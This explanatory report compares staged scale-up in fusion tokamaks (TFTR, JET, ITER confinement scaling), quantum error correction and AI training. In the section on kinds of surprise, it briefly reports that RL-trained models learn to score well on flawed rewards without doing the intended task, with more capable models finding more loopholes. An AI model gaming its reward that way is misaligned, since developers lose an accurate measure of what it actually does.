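# Scaling up in measured stages: fusion devices, quantum processors and AI training

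## What staged scale-up is and which surprises it is meant to catch

Staged scale-up means growing a technical system in steps and using the results of each step to decide on the next. Fusion laboratories, builders of quantum processors and AI companies all do this in some form, because some of their worst problems and a few of their best discoveries appeared only once their systems had grown.

Tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers that hold hot plasma with magnetic fields, gave an early example. By the start of the 1980s physicists could heat the plasma strongly, but it lost energy faster than they had expected. *This discovery made ITER possible* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2022) compares this to heating a room while opening the windows. In the same years engineers were finishing TFTR in Princeton and JET near Oxford. These belonged to a new generation of tokamaks with at least ten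 times the plasma current of their predecessors, according to Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *50 Years of Fusion Research*.

The poor confinement was a scale-dependent surprise, meaning a problem or benefit that is absent or unnoticed at small scale and appears when the system grows. Growth can be in physical size, heating power, the number of qubits or the amount of training computation. The step ratio is the factor by which a chosen quantity grows from one stage to the next, and it depends heavily on which quantity is chosen. In the jump to the large tokamaks, according to Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, current rose from 0.3 million amperes to between 3 and 7 million, plasma volume from 1 cubic metre to between 35 and 100, and added heating from 0.1 megawatts to between 20 and 40. The step was therefore at least tenfold in current and at least two-hundredfold in added heating.

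### Terms from the three fields

A tokamak has to keep its plasma hot and dense enough for nuclei to collide and fuse. *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Research* (Bell, 2012) defines the energy confinement time as the plasma's stored energy divided by the rate at which it loses heat. A plasma that stores 10 megajoules needs 10 megawatts of heating to stay at its temperature if its confinement time is one second, and 20 megawatts if it is half a second.

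Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion power produced divided by the heating power put into the plasma. JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.67, while the designers of ITER, a much larger international tokamak under construction in southern France, aim for 500 megawatts from 50, according to ITER's *60 years of progress*. Both figures are for the reactor fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium (D-T), two heavy forms of hydrogen. D-T operation produces far more fusion power than deuterium alone, but its energetic neutrons make the machine radioactive, so operators put it off until they know the machine well. They must also guard against disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma that dump its energy on the machine.

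The basic component of a quantum computer is the physical qubit, a single hardware element that holds quantum information. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024), the best machines with many qubits perform two-qubit operations with about 99.9% accuracy, but many applications need fewer than one error in ten billion operations. A logical qubit is meant to close that gap by encoding one protected unit of quantum information in many error-prone physical qubits. Code distance measures the size of the encoding, and a larger distance tolerates more simultaneous errors. In the surface code, the scheme Google uses, a logical qubit of distance *d* takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, or 17 at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7.

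AI developers train a large language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), which now makes up a large part of frontier training, developers then reward the model for outcomes, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Developers forecast the results of bigger runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate performance to size. For example, a scaling law can relate the error in predicting text to the amount of computation used. Instead of raw computation, some developers count effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

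### Three kinds of surprise

Small systems can give more warning of some scale-dependent surprises than of others. They give the most warning when a known effect grows faster than predicted. When a tokamak plasma disrupts, for example, some electrons can accelerate to very high energies and penetrate the wall. Ratynskaia, Hoelzl and colleagues (2025) report in *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* that operators of present machines avoid large beams of these runaway electrons fairly easily, and usually need a special recipe to make one at all. Models suggest that in ITER, beams of several million amperes may be very difficult or even impossible to avoid if the plasma disrupts at full current. Physicists have known about the avalanche process behind these beams for decades and expect it to worsen in ITER, but extrapolating from routine operation of today's machines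 would badly underestimate the risk.

Google's engineers measured a milder case in leakage, in which a qubit slips into a higher energy state outside the two that the computation uses. Clearing leakage from the data qubits in every cycle made little difference to a distance-3 code but helped the distance-5 code a good deal. The factor by which the larger code outperformed the smaller one rose by 35%. The rate of detected errors, a common measure of hardware quality, fell by only 12%, so relying on it alone would have led engineers to underrate the repair. In AI, the exploitation of flawed rewards may similarly become a bigger problem with scale. Developers know from small RL runs that models learn to score well without doing the intended task, but a more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one could not.

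A threshold gives less warning, because a system well below it shows little or nothing of what happens above it. On 4 February 1982, physicists at the ASDEX tokamak in Garching saw the confinement of a strongly heated plasma suddenly improve by about a factor of two. They named the new state H-mode, for high confinement, and the old one L-mode. Wagner (2007), who led the work, reports in *A quarter-century of H-mode studies* that the transition requires a minimum heating power and that the plasma is in either L-mode or H-mode, with no accessible state in between. There was some warning just below the minimum, where pulses of heat from the plasma's core could set off brief periods of H-mode when they reached the edge.

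Physicists can calculate the threshold for quantum error correction in advance. If *p* is the error rate of the physical qubits, *p*ₜ the threshold rate, and *d* the code distance, which is larger in bigger codes, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (*p*/*p*ₜ) raised to the power (*d* + 1)/2. Increasing the distance by two therefore halves the logical error rate if physical errors are at half the threshold rate, but doubles it if they are at twice the threshold. Google Quantum AI measured a reduction in the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14 for each increase of two in distance, up to distance 7. The processor crossed the threshold because its components improved, but proving that it had crossed required comparing codes of different sizes.

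In OpenAI's GPT-3 family of 2020, the smaller models mostly failed to add three-digit numbers and the largest mostly succeeded. Some of that jump comes from the scoring, because a test that accepts only fully correct answers hides gradual improvement. Researchers therefore dispute how many such jumps are real thresholds.

An interaction between parts that did not exist at small scale gives the least warning of all. A D-T reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, of which 3.5 million go to a helium nucleus that the magnetic field can trap and the rest to a neutron that escapes. The trapped nuclei therefore heat the plasma with about a fifth of the fusion power, or Q/5 times the external heating. For JET at a Q of 0.67, that is 13% of what the heaters supplied. For ITER at a Q of 10, it would be twice the external heating, so the external heaters would supply only a third of the heat going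 into the plasma. The fusion products can also cause instabilities, which Bell lists among the findings of TFTR's D-T experiments. A small deuterium machine has almost none of this feedback to study.

A burst of radiation can disturb dozens of neighbouring qubits on a quantum chip at once, but testing one qubit cannot show that errors occur together. Similarly, a developer can thoroughly test one AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, and still not know what a thousand copies will do when they can exchange messages.

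Some surprises are favourable but bring problems that become serious at a larger size. In ITER's *How Fritz Wagner "discovered" the H-Mode*, Wagner recalls the transition to H-mode: "It wasn't predicted, it just happened." ITER's design now depends on H-mode, but H-mode also produces violent bursts of energy at the plasma edge. These are tolerable in ASDEX Upgrade, the successor to ASDEX. ITER's vessel will have four times the radius of ASDEX Upgrade's, and the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics expects its bursts to be ten to fifteen times as strong, enough to melt the wall unless operators suppress them.

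### The working cycle

In staged scale-up, engineers repeat a cycle. They predict how the larger system will behave, scale up, and compare measurements with the prediction. Then they proceed, repair or stop. For the measurements they need diagnostics, which are instruments or tests that show what is happening inside the system, not just whether it met its target.

Google's hunt for rare errors went through this cycle more than once. The team predicted, following the rule above, that each increase in code distance would divide the error rate by a constant factor. They tested this at low error rates with repetition codes, which correct only one type of error and so reach a large distance with few qubits. On an earlier processor, the improvement stopped at about one error per million error-correction cycles, because high-energy impacts struck roughly every ten seconds and upset many qubits together.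 To fix this, the engineers altered the junctions inside the qubits so that the stray particles an impact creates could no longer easily pass through them.

The team then ran a distance-29 code on a 72-qubit processor for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours of processor time. Between distances 5 and 11, the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 per step, in line with the rule. Above distance 15, it departed from the rule and levelled off near one error in ten billion cycles. Six large bursts of errors, about one an hour, caused the failures of the biggest codes. Google Quantum AI could not yet explain the bursts. Smaller codes fail so much more often for ordinary reasons that an hourly burst does not noticeably change their error rate.

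In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) monitored 60 qubits with a set of three measurements repeated every 5 microseconds. Earlier experiments had sampled every 100 microseconds and tracked only qubits losing their energy. The team found that radiation impacts still shifted the qubits' frequencies, by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. A shift of 1 megahertz is enough to turn a qubit's phase through a full circle within one correction cycle. When the team ran a repetition code beside the monitored qubits, the phase errors and the code's error detections rose at the same times and in the same places. This is good evidence that impacts disturb error correction, but it does not fully explain the hourly failures. The team detected a burst every 71 seconds, so most impacts presumably do less harm than those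 six. The team proposes traps for the vibrations or stray particles as the next repair.

Without a prediction, nobody can say whether a result is surprising. The physicists at ASDEX informally expected a long series of heated plasmas to keep giving uniform results, so the control room noticed at once when the readings changed mid-series. Many there first blamed impurities in the plasma, and colleagues abroad suspected a measuring error until Wagner persuaded them at a meeting in Baltimore that September. Prediction is still the weak part of the cycle for H-mode. As of 2022, no numerical model could derive the transition to H-mode from the underlying physics, so ITER's planners could not calculate from theory alone how easily their machine would reach it.

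Researchers learn little from even a dramatic failure if they lack diagnostics. Runaway electrons have melted, cracked and cratered tokamak walls for decades, and caused a costly water leak in France's Tore Supra. A 2001 review called the damage hard to quantify, and Ratynskaia and colleagues find that it still is, more than twenty years later. Most of the evidence comes from accidents, which provide too little information about the beam and the wall's response to test a model. The first controlled experiments came only in 2023 and 2024, at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, where researchers fitted graphite domes with temperature and radiation sensors and steered runaway beams into them. Instruments were recording when the impact blew the top off a dome.

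In ASDEX, the density and stored energy served as scores, showing that confinement had improved but not why. Wagner and his colleagues compared every measurement they had at the moment of transition with those from a plasma that stayed in L-mode, and found no difference. Two X-ray views eventually served as the diagnostic that located the cause. When H-mode began, the signal from just inside the plasma's edge rose while the signal from outside it collapsed, so a barrier to heat and particles had formed between them.

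The last element is a decision that is still open when the results arrive. Construction of four large tokamaks began between 1976 and 1979, and Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory describes them as very large steps "taken before all the R&D was completed". Discouraging results on heated plasmas could still change how physicists ran those machines, but they came too late to change the machines' size.

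### Generations, campaigns and pauses

Builders can stage growth across generations of machines or within one machine. A new generation can differ in size and shape, but it takes years to build. TFTR took six years, and Rich Hawryluk, who worked at Princeton at the time, calls it "an incredible extrapolation" in ITER's *Taking the Big Leap*, arguably a greater one than ITER. Builders therefore get few steps across generations, and each tends to be large.

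Within one machine, operators raise the power, the current or the share of tritium while the hardware stays largely the same. ITER's first research campaign will use temporary tungsten wall panels so that its operators can learn to handle disruptions and runaway electrons before installing the expensive, actively cooled panels for D-T operation. Google similarly used a single chip to compare a distance-7 code with nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes covering the same area. An AI company can test a model at intervals during one training run. This kind of staging is cheaper and allows finer steps, but it cannot reveal problems that appear only at a larger size.

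A pause point, which nuclear engineers call a hold point, is a planned stop that a project passes only when the people responsible are satisfied with specified evidence. The team already knows which measurements it needs and what result would let it continue. ITER's change of wall panels is a natural place for a pause point, since the machine has to stop anyway and the next phase puts more expensive parts at risk. An unplanned pause is a response to an unexpected finding, as when AI companies suspended some of their RL training in the summer of 2026. The team then has to find out what went wrong while also settling the conditions for restarting, often as the cost of the idle machine mounts.

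## Choosing the size of the next step

Engineers have to fix the size of a machine years before they can measure how it performs, so they extrapolate from smaller ones, usually with a power law. If confinement time grows as some quantity raised to the power *a*, multiplying that quantity by a step ratio *r* multiplies the confinement time by *r*ᵃ. The exponent comes from a fit to existing machines and always has some error. If the true exponent is *a* + *d*, the prediction is off by a factor of *r*ᵈ.

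If the true exponent is 0.1 higher than the estimate, the result will be 7% above the prediction when the quantity doubles, 26% above it when the quantity grows tenfold and 58% above it when the quantity grows a hundredfold. If the true exponent is 0.1 lower, the result will fall short by 7%, 21% and 37%. The same arithmetic applies to the scaling laws that AI developers fit to small training runs.

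*d* depends on the range of sizes that the existing machines cover. Suppose two machines differ in size by a factor of three, and measurement error leaves the ratio of their confinement times uncertain by 10%. Because of the resulting error in the fitted exponent, the predicted confinement time is uncertain by about 10% for a machine three times larger than the bigger of the two, 21% for one nine times larger, and 33% for one 27 times larger. A step that repeats the factor already explored is therefore fairly safe, as long as the trend continues.

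The weak point of the *r*ᵈ rule is its assumption that the same physical processes still dominate at the new size and that only the fitted exponent is slightly wrong. If a different process takes over beyond the range of the data, the old exponent no longer applies, and the prediction may be far off even if *d* is small.

Fusion physicists found that confinement time followed a different rule once they began to heat their plasmas strongly. *TFTR and Other Large Tokamaks* (Furth, 1986) describes a favourable rule for plasmas heated only by their own current, in which confinement time rose in proportion to the density and to the cube of the plasma's size. Under strong added heating, confinement time instead falls roughly as the inverse square root of the heating power. Quadrupling the power then only doubles the stored energy, which would quadruple if confinement time stayed constant.

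The Soviet T-20 tokamak design shows how much such a change can matter. In 1975 its planners assumed a confinement time of 2 seconds. Kardaun (2017), in *Reflections on plasma confinement and operational boundaries*, applied formulas from later decades to the same design and found 0.82 seconds in H-mode and 0.5 seconds in L-mode, at 50 megawatts of heating. At the time of the planners' study, nobody knew that strong heating degrades confinement, that plasma density has an upper limit tied to the current, or that H-mode exists. An error bar on the 1975 exponents could not have accounted for these effects. The Soviet programme turned to a smaller machine, T-15, later in the decade.

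### The formula behind ITER

By the 1990s physicists had data from many strongly heated tokamaks and could fit the exponents under conditions closer to those of a reactor. The ITER Expert Group's *ITER Physics Basis* (1998) contains several such fits for H-mode. The standard one has the unlovely name IPB98(y,2), and EFDA, the body that coordinated European fusion research, presented it as the confinement design rule for today's ITER. It gives the energy confinement time τ in seconds as

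τ = 0.0562 × *I*⁰·⁹³ × *B*⁰·¹⁵ × *n*⁰·⁴¹ × *P*⁻⁰·⁶⁹ × *R*¹·⁹⁷ × ε⁰·⁵⁸ × κ⁰·⁷⁸ × *M*⁰·¹⁹

| Quantity | Exponent | ITER's value | Factor in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I*, plasma current (millions of amperes) | 0.93 | 15 | 12.4 |
| *B*, magnetic field around the ring (tesla) | 0.15 | 5.3 | 1.28 |
| *n*, electron density (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | 0.41 | 10.1 | 2.58 |
| *P*, heat lost by the plasma (megawatts) | −0.69 | 87 | 0.046 |
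| *R*, major radius, from the ring's axis to the middle of the plasma (metres) | 1.97 | 6.2 | 36.4 |
| ε, inverse aspect ratio: the plasma's own radius divided by *R* | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| κ, elongation: the cross-section's area relative to a circle of the same width | 0.78 | 1.7 | 1.51 |
| *M*, average ion mass (2 for deuterium, 3 for tritium) | 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.19 |

Multiplying the factors by 0.0562 gives 3.6 seconds. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confinement scaling with machine size*, obtain 3.62 seconds from the same formula for a representative ITER plasma, and Kardaun lists 3.66 seconds as the design value at 87 megawatts. Bell (2012), in *Progress and Outstanding Challenges in Tokamak Research*, estimates that ITER needs a confinement time of roughly 4 seconds to reach a Q of about 10, so the predicted time leaves little margin.

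The exponents are the reason tokamaks grew. Doubling the radius with everything else fixed nearly quadruples the confinement time, and doubling the current nearly doubles it. Doubling the heating cuts the confinement time by 38%, so the stored energy rises by only 24%.

The fit is based on 1,310 measurements, and its typical error within that set is 14.5%. The expert group published five versions, which differ mainly in the choice of data. All five matched their data about equally well, but for the larger ITER planned at the time, with a current of 21 million amperes, they predicted energy confinement times from 4.9 to 6.0 seconds, with IPB98(y,2) giving the lowest value.

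For that machine, *ITER Physics Basis* gives a central estimate of 5.5 seconds, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 6.8. This interval holds only if a simple power law is the right kind of formula, which the expert group doubted. Using a single power law means assuming that one kind of turbulence, with one characteristic size, carries all the heat. In H-mode, small-scale turbulence probably dominates in the core while bursts of instability shape the edge, and the two may not scale in the same way. Curved formulas, in which the exponents change with the plasma's condition, gave predictions from 4.4 to 7.3 seconds. The group therefore also published a wider interval of 3.5 to 8 seconds. At 3.5 seconds, the machine would have reached a Q of just over 6. Throughout the narrower interval it would have ignited, meaning that fusion alone would keep the plasma hot, though at the low end it might have needed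 more current or density.

The wider interval runs from 36% below the central estimate to 45% above it. Applying those percentages to the 3.6 seconds for today's ITER would give a range of about 2.3 to 5.2 seconds. That probably overstates the uncertainty a little, since today's ITER is smaller and so lies closer to the data.

Newer data have lowered the estimate. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, 2021) added measurements from JET and ASDEX Upgrade with metal walls and fitted a new formula, ITPA20. It predicts a confinement time of 3.07 ± 0.46 seconds for ITER, 15% less than the old formula did. The exponent of the major radius fell from 1.97 to 1.71, and to 1.19 in a variant of the fit. By the *r*ᵈ rule, a drop of 0.26 in that exponent would on its own lower the prediction by about 17% when scaling from JET's radius of 3 metres to ITER's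 6.2. This is close to the actual 15% partly by luck, because the other exponents changed as well. Larger tokamaks also carry more current, so a fit can attribute more of the good confinement to current and less to radius without matching the data any worse.

Hall and colleagues doubt that this overlap between radius and current explains the whole decline. They found that the radius exponent fell from 1.7 to 1.4 to 1.3 across three generations of the database, then used a search algorithm to identify the newer measurements that lowered it most. The remaining measurements still show a strong dependence on size, as expected, because the team had removed the ones that weaken it. The removed measurements cluster in two regions, one with low plasma pressure and fairly frequent collisions, the other with high pressure and rare collisions.

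A fit to the influential measurements predicts an energy confinement time of 1.9 seconds for ITER, and a fit to the rest predicts 3.8 seconds. ITER's planned operating point lies outside both groups, but a statistical classifier gives it an 84% probability of belonging to the second. That probability is less reassuring than it sounds, because the classifier sorted known measurements correctly only about three times in four. The researchers call the 1.9-second fit descriptive rather than predictive.

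The formula's exponent for density, 0.41, is also in question. Sips (2018) concludes from data on ITER-like plasmas that confinement in ITER will probably not rise with density. Sips also objects that ITER's planners subtract the heat radiated by the core from *P*, while the database for present machines does not, which makes the comparison inconsistent. A *P* 10% higher would shorten the computed confinement time by about 6%. Sips still finds the data consistent with ITER's goals at 15 million amperes.

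### Matching a small plasma to a large one

Aircraft designers can learn about a full-sized wing from a small model if the ratios that govern the airflow are the same in the wind tunnel as in flight. Fusion physicists do something similar. Boris Kadomtsev, a Soviet theorist, observed that the loss of heat from a plasma's core should depend on three pure numbers, apart from the plasma's shape and a list of other conditions that experimenters can in principle control:

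- Collisionality measures how often collisions interrupt the orbits of particles trapped in the magnetic field.
- Normalised pressure is the plasma's pressure divided by the pressure of the magnetic field.
- Normalised gyroradius is the radius of the small circles in which ions spiral around the field lines, divided by the radius of the plasma.

A smaller tokamak can match a larger one in collisionality and in the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. According to *ITER Physics Basis*, its density must vary as *B*⁴ᐟ³*R*⁻¹ᐟ³ and its temperature as *B*²ᐟ³*R*¹ᐟ³, where *B* is the magnetic field and *R* the major radius. The 21-million-ampere ITER design would have had a field of 5.7 tesla, a major radius of 8.1 metres, a density of 10²⁰ per cubic metre and a central temperature of 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV). For JET, at 2.5 tesla and 2.9 metres, the rule gives 0.47 × 10²⁰ per cubic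 metre and 8.2 keV, both within its normal operating range.

The third number, the normalised gyroradius, is the hardest to match. With the other two fixed, it falls as the machine gets larger or its field gets stronger, so a small machine can match a large one only with a much stronger field. JET would need about 20 tesla to match that ITER design in all three numbers, and even 4 tesla was an ambitious target for it. At 2.5 tesla, JET's normalised gyroradius is 4.6 times too large. Physicists therefore match the other two numbers and extrapolate in the normalised gyroradius.

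Teams at JET and the smaller DIII-D first tested the principle by preparing plasmas with the same three numbers but very different sizes. DIII-D's plasma had a radius of 0.56 metres in a field of 2.10 tesla, and JET's had a radius of 0.97 metres in a field of 1.07 tesla. If the principle holds, confinement time multiplied by field strength must be the same in both machines. The measured times were 0.10 seconds at DIII-D and 0.20 seconds at JET, giving a product of 0.21 in each case.

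Next, each team varied the normalised gyroradius within its own machine and measured how confinement responded. A team can vary this number by less than a factor of two in a single machine, so a 15% error in the stored energy leaves a large error in the exponent.

| Machine | Range covered in the scan | Distance to the 21-million-ampere ITER | Error in the exponent | Predicted confinement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
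| DIII-D | 1.6-fold | 7.7-fold | 0.4 | 28 ± 18 seconds |
| JET | 1.9-fold | 5.5-fold | 0.3 | 6.4 ± 3 seconds |

For DIII-D, the factor *r*ᵈ is 7.7 to the power 0.4, or 2.3 in either direction. JET, the larger machine, required a shorter extrapolation, and its result was close to the estimate from the empirical formulas. The expert group recommended combining scans from the largest and smallest tokamaks, since JET and Britain's small COMPASS-D together would cover a much wider range than either could alone.

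TFTR came closer to ITER in gyroradius than JET did in these comparisons. In *TFTR Twenty Year Perspective*, Meade compares the core of one TFTR D-T plasma with that of the 1997 ITER design. Central normalised pressure was 7.3% in TFTR and 5% in ITER, and the collision measure was 0.001 in TFTR and 0.002 in ITER. The gyroradius was 0.006 of the plasma radius in TFTR and 0.002 in ITER, so it must be extrapolated by a factor of three. Meade therefore expects the basic physics in the two cores to be similar.

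But TFTR and ITER also differ in the ratio of ion to electron temperature, which the three numbers don't capture. TFTR's ions were at 32 keV and its electrons at 13.5, while both would be at 20 in ITER. Plasmas with ions much hotter than their electrons lose less heat, according to *ITER Physics Basis*, and ITER cannot run that way because its ions and electrons have time to share their energy. ITER's plasma will also rotate less than the plasma in most present machines. The particle beams that heat those machines also push the plasma around the ring, and when neighbouring layers rotate at different speeds they break up turbulence. None of the gyroradius scans completed by 1998 had held rotation constant, so some of the good confinement in them may not carry over to ITER.

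### The dispute over turbulence

Physicists also tried to calculate the heat loss directly. Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues simulated the turbulence that arises when the ion temperature falls too steeply from the core to the edge (*Quantitative predictions of tokamak energy confinement from first-principles simulations with kinetic effects*, 1995). They condensed the simulations into a model called IFS/PPPL, after their institutes in Texas and Princeton, and tested it against data from TFTR.

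In this model, once the temperature gradient exceeds a critical value, turbulence carries heat out so fast that the gradient can hardly steepen further. Physicists call such a plasma stiff. Because the gradient is nearly fixed, more heating raises the core temperature little, and the core temperature depends mainly on the temperature at the edge. IPB98(y,2) has no term for the edge temperature.

The model predicted that the original ITER would perform poorly. The journal *Science* reported this in December 1996 under the headline "Turbulence May Sink Titanic Reactor". According to Fusion Program Notes (1996), the article said turbulent heat conduction would probably be strong enough to seriously undermine the machine's performance. Marshall Rosenbluth, ITER's chief scientist, called the theory "a remarkable intellectual achievement".

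Results from TFTR had given the critics good reason to distrust empirical formulas. Meade reports that thorough cleaning of the machine's inner wall raised a combined measure of density, temperature and confinement 28-fold, with the current, field and heating power unchanged. A formula based on such settings cannot explain that increase. The turbulence model could explain most of it, because a cleaner wall allowed the plasma's edge to get hotter. When TFTR's operators deliberately varied the edge temperature, the central temperature rose and fell with it, as the model predicted.

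The model had gaps, and its developers acknowledged some of them. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *Breakthroughs in Understanding Tokamak Plasma Turbulence* claims success for the main core region of many plasmas but says that much work remained on the edge and on sheared flows. The edge matters because, in a stiff plasma, a forecast of fusion power can be no more accurate than the forecast of conditions at the edge.

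*ITER Physics Basis* contains much of the case against the pessimistic forecast. It reports tests of several models on a standard set of plasmas from four tokamaks, with each model given the measured temperature near the edge. Among the models based on physical theory, a revised IFS/PPPL model and one called Multi-mode did best, and both predicted the stored energy above the edge to within about 24%. For ITER, however, Multi-mode predicted about three times as much fusion power as the revised IFS/PPPL model. Across all the models tested, the highest forecast was six times the lowest. Agreement with existing machines therefore could not show which model to trust for a larger one.

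Another objection was technical. To save computing time, the Texas and Princeton team had treated the plasma as a set of fluids, with corrections for the ions' spiralling motion. More fundamental simulations, which track the distribution of particles in both position and velocity, showed considerably less heat loss. Forecasts for ITER based on these simulations were generally higher, at about the level predicted by the empirical formulas.

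The first version of the model had also left out the effect of sheared flow, which suppresses turbulence. Once the modellers included it, every model they tested predicted at least 1,000 megawatts of fusion power, a Q of 10, if the temperature near the edge reached 4 keV. The argument then became whether ITER's edge would get that hot, and nobody had a tested model of the edge.

Later measurements confirmed much of the critics' physics. By 2012, according to Bell, simulations of ion-scale turbulence reproduced the fluctuations measured in DIII-D, and a model with sheared flow matched TFTR's results over a range of heating powers. Turbulence at the much smaller electron scale was still out of reach. The critics were therefore right about the kind of turbulence and the importance of the edge, but their early figures for ITER were probably too pessimistic.

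No experiment has tested the forecast, because the partners replaced the original ITER with a smaller design before building anything. For the new design, *Chapter 2: Plasma confinement and transport* (2007) finds that empirical formulas, dimensionless scaling and turbulence models all predict enough confinement for a Q of 10, with similar uncertainties. This agreement is an improvement on the disagreement of 1996, but the three methods draw on data from many of the same machines and could all be wrong in the same way.

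### Small steps or large ones

If the exponent is uncertain by 0.1, an extrapolation over a single hundredfold step could be off by 58%. With two tenfold steps, each extrapolation could be off by 26%, and with four steps of about 3.2 times, by 12%. In practice the errors are smaller for later steps, because each new machine widens the range of the fit and so reduces the uncertainty in the exponent. More importantly, if a new mechanism appears partway, it shows up in a machine that costs a fraction of the final one.

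Each additional generation of devices takes time and money. At TFTR's pace, building four generations would take 24 years, not counting the time needed for experiments.

Large steps save those years but change many things at once. Meade reports that TFTR's designers planned a machine with more current and heating power than ATC, a Princeton tokamak of 1974, and a different fuel. It was also meant to have about a hundred times ATC's magnetic energy, a thousand times its pulse length and a hundred million times its fusion power. If such a machine falls short, its operators have to work out which of these changes is to blame. They can then vary some of them separately, but only over the narrow range that one machine allows.

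A designer can also allow for uncertainty by building in a margin. Meade notes that a tokamak of ordinary proportions needs a current of about 3 million amperes to hold the energetic helium nuclei that D-T fusion produces, and that the original ITER needed 21 million because ordinary confinement is so much worse than the best that TFTR achieved. For the smaller ITER, designers relied partly on flexibility. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2000) calls flexibility essential for dealing with uncertainty in the projections, since it lets operators change how they run the plasma if it behaves differently from the forecast.

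Furth proposed a compromise in 1986. A fairly small machine would try to reach ignition, with experiments beginning around the end of 1992, while construction of a much larger test reactor started in the early 1990s. Overlapping the two would have saved years, and Furth hoped for an operating fusion reactor around 2000. But the small machine's data on deuterium-tritium operation were not expected until about 1995, probably too late to change the test reactor's size, as with the large tokamaks of the 1970s.

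## From TFTR and JET to ITER: what each generation of machine revealed

Physicists at Princeton proposed TFTR in mid-1974 and won approval for it in 1976. They had to study large plasmas, learn to engineer at reactor scale, and produce 1 to 10 megajoules of fusion energy from deuterium and tritium in a single pulse. The pulses would last about a second, so this meant 1 to 10 megawatts of fusion power, compared with about a tenth of a watt from the deuterium plasmas in Princeton's ATC.

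### A thousandfold step

Meade lists ATC's results alongside the targets for TFTR. The last column below adds JET's record 1997 pulse, with figures from Keilhacker's *Fusion Physics Progress on JET* (1999) and Kishimoto's *Tokamak Experiments* (1998).

| Quantity | ATC, 1974 | TFTR's target | Increase | JET's record pulse, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current (millions of amperes) | 0.3 | 3 | about 10 | 4.2 |
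| Added heating (megawatts) | 0.2 | 30 | about 100 | 25.4 |
| Ion temperature (keV) | 1 | 10 | about 10 | 28 |
| Density × temperature × confinement time (10²⁰ keV seconds per cubic metre) | 0.01 | 10 | about 1,000 | 9 |
| Fusion power (megawatts) | 0.0000001 | 10 | about 100 million | 16.1 |

Physicists call the product in the fourth row the triple product. It shows how close a plasma is to keeping itself hot by fusion.

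A thousandfold step in the triple product is hard to call staging, if staging means that each machine is close enough to the last for its results to be predictable. But the gap narrowed while the large machines were under construction. By the spring of 1983, according to Europhysics News (1983), successive tokamaks had raised the triple product 30-fold since 1975, which left the new generation to raise it roughly another 30-fold.

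The planners also had no stable prediction of confinement to test. Meade says predictions "oscillated widely" over three decades, and several of the shifts came between TFTR's proposal and its first strongly heated plasmas. The proposal relied on a theory of turbulence in which heat losses rose steeply as the ions got hotter. After another Princeton tokamak, PLT, produced very hot ions in 1978, physicists adopted a more optimistic model, which low-power heating experiments elsewhere seemed to support. Experiments at higher power in the early 1980s then showed that confinement worsened as heating increased. Rich Hawryluk recalls in ITER's account: "We didn't know at that time how many outstanding scientific and technical issues remained."

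TFTR therefore fits the definition of staged scale-up only loosely. Its builders acted on the results of earlier machines and meant to use their own to design the next one. But the forecast of its confinement time had changed so often that almost any result would have agreed with one version.

### Goldston's scaling and the supershots

*Initial confinement studies of ohmically heated plasmas* (1984) reports confinement times of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in TFTR plasmas heated only by their own current. Comparison with two smaller Princeton machines supported the rule that confinement time grows with the cube of size. The larger JET reached about 1 second with the same kind of heating.

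Strong heating changed the picture, as it had in smaller tokamaks. In 1984 Robert Goldston, a physicist at Princeton, fitted a formula to data from several of them. In its simplest form, confinement time rises in proportion to the plasma current *I* and falls with the square root of the heating power *P*:

τ ∝ *I* / √*P*

A follow-up study, *Global energy confinement scaling for neutral-beam-heated tokamaks*, used 677 discharges from seven machines heated by beams of fast atoms. JET's results under strong heating between 1984 and 1986 also followed Goldston's scaling, even at currents of millions of amperes. Extrapolation from smaller machines had correctly predicted that confinement would worsen as heating power increased.

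The formula shows why more heating could not help. In a machine of fixed size, density times temperature is proportional to the stored energy, τ × *P*, so the triple product is proportional to τ²*P*. When τ varies as *I*/√*P*, the heating power cancels out, leaving *I*². Extra heating makes the plasma hotter but also shortens its confinement time, so the plasma gets no closer to ignition. Only more current or a bigger machine would help. According to Meade, this scaling implied that TFTR would produce less than 1 megawatt of D-T fusion power, below the bottom of the target range, and that the helium nuclei from fusion would have negligible effects.

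European engineers responded by raising the current. They upgraded JET's power supplies between 1986 and 1988 and ran plasma currents of up to 7.1 million amperes, above the design limit of 4.8 million. They showed that a strongly heated plasma in H-mode could again reach a confinement time of about 1 second if its current was high enough. Keilhacker reports that these results led European designers to raise the current of their planned reactor, NET, to 20 million amperes, and that ITER's designers then chose 21 to 24 million.

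At Princeton, TFTR's plasma rested against a limiter, a surface of carbon tiles that absorbs fuel and releases it again as cold gas during a pulse, a process called recycling. In May and June 1986, a team led by Strachan ran long series of cleaning discharges to drive the gas out of the tiles. In the plasmas that followed, the density was concentrated at the centre and the ions were much hotter. Together these changes produced the 28-fold gain in the triple product, with the plasma current unchanged at 1.4 million amperes, the magnetic field at 4.7 tesla and the heating power at 22 megawatts.

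The team called these plasmas supershots. Under Goldston's scaling, a 28-fold gain would have required 5.3 (√28) times the current, or about 7.4 million amperes. The formula was based on data from ordinary L-mode discharges, so it described the plasmas physicists already knew how to make. In later scans, the confinement time of supershots did not follow the formula's dependence on current or heating power.

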